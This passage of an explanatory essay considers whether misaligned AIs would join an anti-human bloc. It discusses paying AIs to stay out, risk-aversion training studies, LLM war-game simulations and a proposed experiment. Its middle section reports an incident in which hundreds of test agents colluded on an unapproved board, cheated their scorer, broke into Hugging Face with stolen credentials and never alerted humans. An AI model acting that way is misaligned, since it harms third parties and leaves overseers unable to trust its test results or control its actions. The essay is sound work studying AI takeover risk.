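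With an AI like this, humans could raise *H* to 0.98 for $394. Even if the bloc left bystanders nothing, sitting out would then be worth about 0.69 (0.70 × 0.98), compared with 0.32 for joining.

Forethought also considers whether other misaligned AIs could outbid humans. If the AI thinks humans are 51 per cent likely to pay and a rival at most 50 per cent, it takes the $394 even if the rival offers the universe. Humans should have the advantage if they have a long record of paying, because an offer from an unknown AI might be a trap. But if the AI trusted the rival more than humans, raising the human offer would not win it over.

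The total price also depends on whether an AI's copies are selfish. Copies that care about each other's income as much as their own might need only one payment between them, while selfish copies would each need their own. Forethought recommends paying every copy because the amounts are so small.

The proposal would not stop an AI that was nearly certain of winning. It could also go wrong if training made an AI so cautious that it preferred stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment. Developers can train AIs only on small, safe gambles, so they would have to hope that the caution carries over to a real chance of taking control.

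Another reader of Forethought's newsletter was concerned that buying off weaker AIs might prevent the failed rebellions that would otherwise alert people to the danger. The newsletter's reply was that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment, or that of others, would provide a similar warning without the damage.

Researchers have begun to test whether this kind of training works. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though they had been given one of these descriptions. They aimed for moderate caution, so that a model would choose a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a certain $5.

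All four models easily followed such a description when it was in their instructions. Training them to behave that way without the description worked well for the two Gemma models on the main test and less well for the two Qwen models. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work, the best Qwen versions picked the right option an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the test's format. For the Gemma models, training on the format worked at least as well as the other training.

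The training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. An AI that cares mostly about immediate rewards might be easier to pay, but it would be less interested in money held in escrow. The tests involved only hypothetical choices, so they cannot show how a model would respond to a real invitation to join a bloc.

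## What AI agents have done when others invited them to join

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents received a real invitation to help attack a company, though not to take control from humans. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

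*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

### Who joined and who declined

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and one of them started the message board by asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Many hoped to find out from private data at Hugging Face.

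Most agents that could join the attack did so quickly. Of 533 that had been on the board at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part, though some only briefly. Participation had been about 20 per cent until one agent showed that it could get data out of the company's servers. The agents that joined after that look a little like the states that joined Germany in 1940 and 1941, when it seemed to be winning. But the breakthrough also made the attack more useful to each agent, whatever the others did.

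The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Orders from another agent or a division of labour influenced 25, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these figures in detail.

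About 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part in the attack, but most of them were apparently not using the board at the time, so the figure doesn't measure refusals. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined entirely, because it judged the activity malicious. For ethical reasons, another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Such limits were rare. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

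### Sacrifice, free-riding and silence

Any agent could have left the work to others and read the results on the board. In the earlier model with five states, each state did best by leaving the work to others. The investigators noticed no such free-riding, although agents preferred work that would help with their own exercise. Most shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were a very small part of the traffic.

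Some agents also risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group. Organisers looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their computing budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

These sacrifices were often small, because the volunteers thought they had little left to lose. But an agent with more at stake withdrew from an experiment on the scorer that it had proposed itself. Others had already tried the experiment at their own risk. When its turn came, the agent put the risk to its exercise at more than 10 per cent and the possible benefit at under 5 per cent.

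No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to contact anyone but did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

This silence may matter more than the number that joined for judging the risk of an anti-human bloc. In the earlier example of a plot against humans, an AI helped the bloc far more by staying silent than by joining. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be only about 5 per cent. But their decisions were not independent, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or an obvious way to do it.

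### Why this is weak evidence about an anti-human bloc

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their behaviour is therefore closer to the decisions of one or two models than to 700 separate decisions. It supports the argument that copies can act together easily, but it provides very little evidence about whether models from rival companies would do so.

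An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions, much as they would a user's request. If so, they joined partly because they had learned to be helpful collaborators.

The agents also shared the goal of passing the test, and a general way to cheat would have helped every agent without leaving less for the others, whereas the members of a victorious anti-human bloc would have to divide what they had won. An agent with an impossible exercise had very little to lose by joining, because it expected to fail alone. Norway and Switzerland had far more to lose by joining a war.

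The agents also did not set out to overpower anyone. They often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. One of the main organisers seems to have lost interest in the attack when it revealed nothing useful about the test. Their lack of a hostile aim is only partly reassuring, because the agents knowingly broke into a real company to improve their scores.

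The evidence has gaps. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, mostly by searching for agents that had used the board, so the joining rate describes agents already involved in something OpenAI had not allowed. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The investigators tried to check the model's work, but could read only a small part of the material themselves and had to trust much of its analysis.

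### Language models as states in 1914

Researchers have also had language models play countries, which makes neutrality an explicit choice. An early example is *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which simulated several historical wars. Its First World War simulation included Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, the United States and the Ottoman Empire, but none of the five small neutrals.

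Each country had a written profile covering its leadership, army, resources, history, policy and public mood. In every round, a country could wait, mobilise, send messages, declare war, or propose an alliance, a peace agreement or a non-intervention treaty. The researchers replaced most country names with letters and changed some details to stop the models from repeating history, but they kept the name of the United States.

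In seven runs with OpenAI's GPT-4, the United States signed at least one non-intervention treaty every time, and the Ottoman Empire did so in six. Signing these treaties was not quite the same as staying neutral, because they bound only the signatories, which could still break them. In one run, Britain declared war on Austria-Hungary after accepting such a treaty with it. The United States also did not always stay out of the war.

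The prompts explain much of this caution. In the United States' profile, the public was "relatively detached and isolationist" and the policy was to stay safe and rich and avoid unprofitable wars. When Hua and colleagues rewrote either the public mood or the policy, the United States sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round of all three runs.

General instructions had a similarly large effect. Wars began in the first round when the researchers encouraged all countries to be aggressive, but no country declared war in ten rounds when they urged caution. By contrast, tripling the size of France's forces or cutting Germany's to a third made no clear difference to whether they fought. Theories of alliance choice would predict some response to such large changes in power, so the models' decisions may have depended more on their character descriptions than on their chances of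 winning.

The researchers also tested how much the models relied on their knowledge of history. When they restored the real names and told the models to repeat history, three models produced almost identical alliances, and none signed a non-intervention treaty. The treaties in the disguised runs therefore probably did not come from the models' memory of 1914. In another test, they trained the weaker GPT-3.5 on 108 examples from an invented history in which the war never happened. Its simulations still ended in a world war. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not relying on memory, but its choices had made little sense even before the training, so the test is not very informative.

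### Six newer models in four crises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, with university students in four training exercises about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options, which instructors had rated by severity. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

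In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second, the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so agreement in the second round was hardly better than chance. This may be partly because the students heard the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas, according to the published prompt, the models had to choose for both rounds in one answer.

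All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too, so the scenarios probably account for some of the increase. The models most often justified their choices as ways to promote stability and reduce tension, which was the leading theme in about 34 to 38 per cent of their explanations. A model's peaceful reasons therefore don't reliably show how cautiously it will act.

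The study cannot show whether one AI would accept another's invitation. A single model chose the actions of every country in a scenario, so no agent had to persuade, trust or betray another. Solopova and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by Kenneth Payne in which models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and used deception. That is closer to a real contest, but neither leader could be neutral because both were already part of the conflict.

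### What a better test would vary

A more informative experiment would put several agents in a harmless simulation and invite each to join a bloc against the humans in charge. Each agent could join, sit out or warn the humans. The researchers would vary the bloc's chance of success, the penalty for failure and how the bloc treats bystanders, while keeping everything else the same.

The earlier example of an AI's choice can supply predictions. Let *p* be the bloc's chance of success, *F* the penalty for joining a bloc that fails, *b* a bystander's payoff if the bloc wins, and *H* its payoff if humans win. A winning member gets 1. If we ignore the agent's own effect on the result, joining is better than sitting out when

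*p* − (1 − *p*)*F* > *pb* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

With *H* at 0.3, an agent that cares only about its own expected payoff should join above these chances of success.

| Bystander's payoff if the bloc wins | No penalty for failure | Penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 0.5 | 38 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 0.9 | 75 per cent | 86 per cent |

If agents switched from sitting out to joining near these values, they would be weighing their interests much as a small state does in the model. If they joined even when the bloc was almost certain to lose, they might be following the group or obeying whoever had asked them. To tell those two explanations apart, the researchers could vary how many agents appear to have joined already and send some agents an equally pressing invitation to a harmless project.

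The experiment should also compare groups of copies with groups of different models, and give some copies the same instructions and others conflicting goals. The agents at OpenAI shared both a model and a goal, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Researchers could also tell some agents that the others are copies and not tell the rest. This would show whether agents cooperate because they know they are alike or because they reason in the same way.

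Researchers should also test whether agents will warn a human. For the test to be fair, the agents should have a clear way to contact one, and the reward for doing so should vary, with no reward in some trials. The researchers would have to check whether the agents thought the situation was real.

Finally, the researchers would need many separate groups, because agents in the same group influence each other. An incident with 700 participants therefore counts as only one group. If 45 of 50 separate groups formed a bloc, the true rate could plausibly be between about 78 and 97 per cent.
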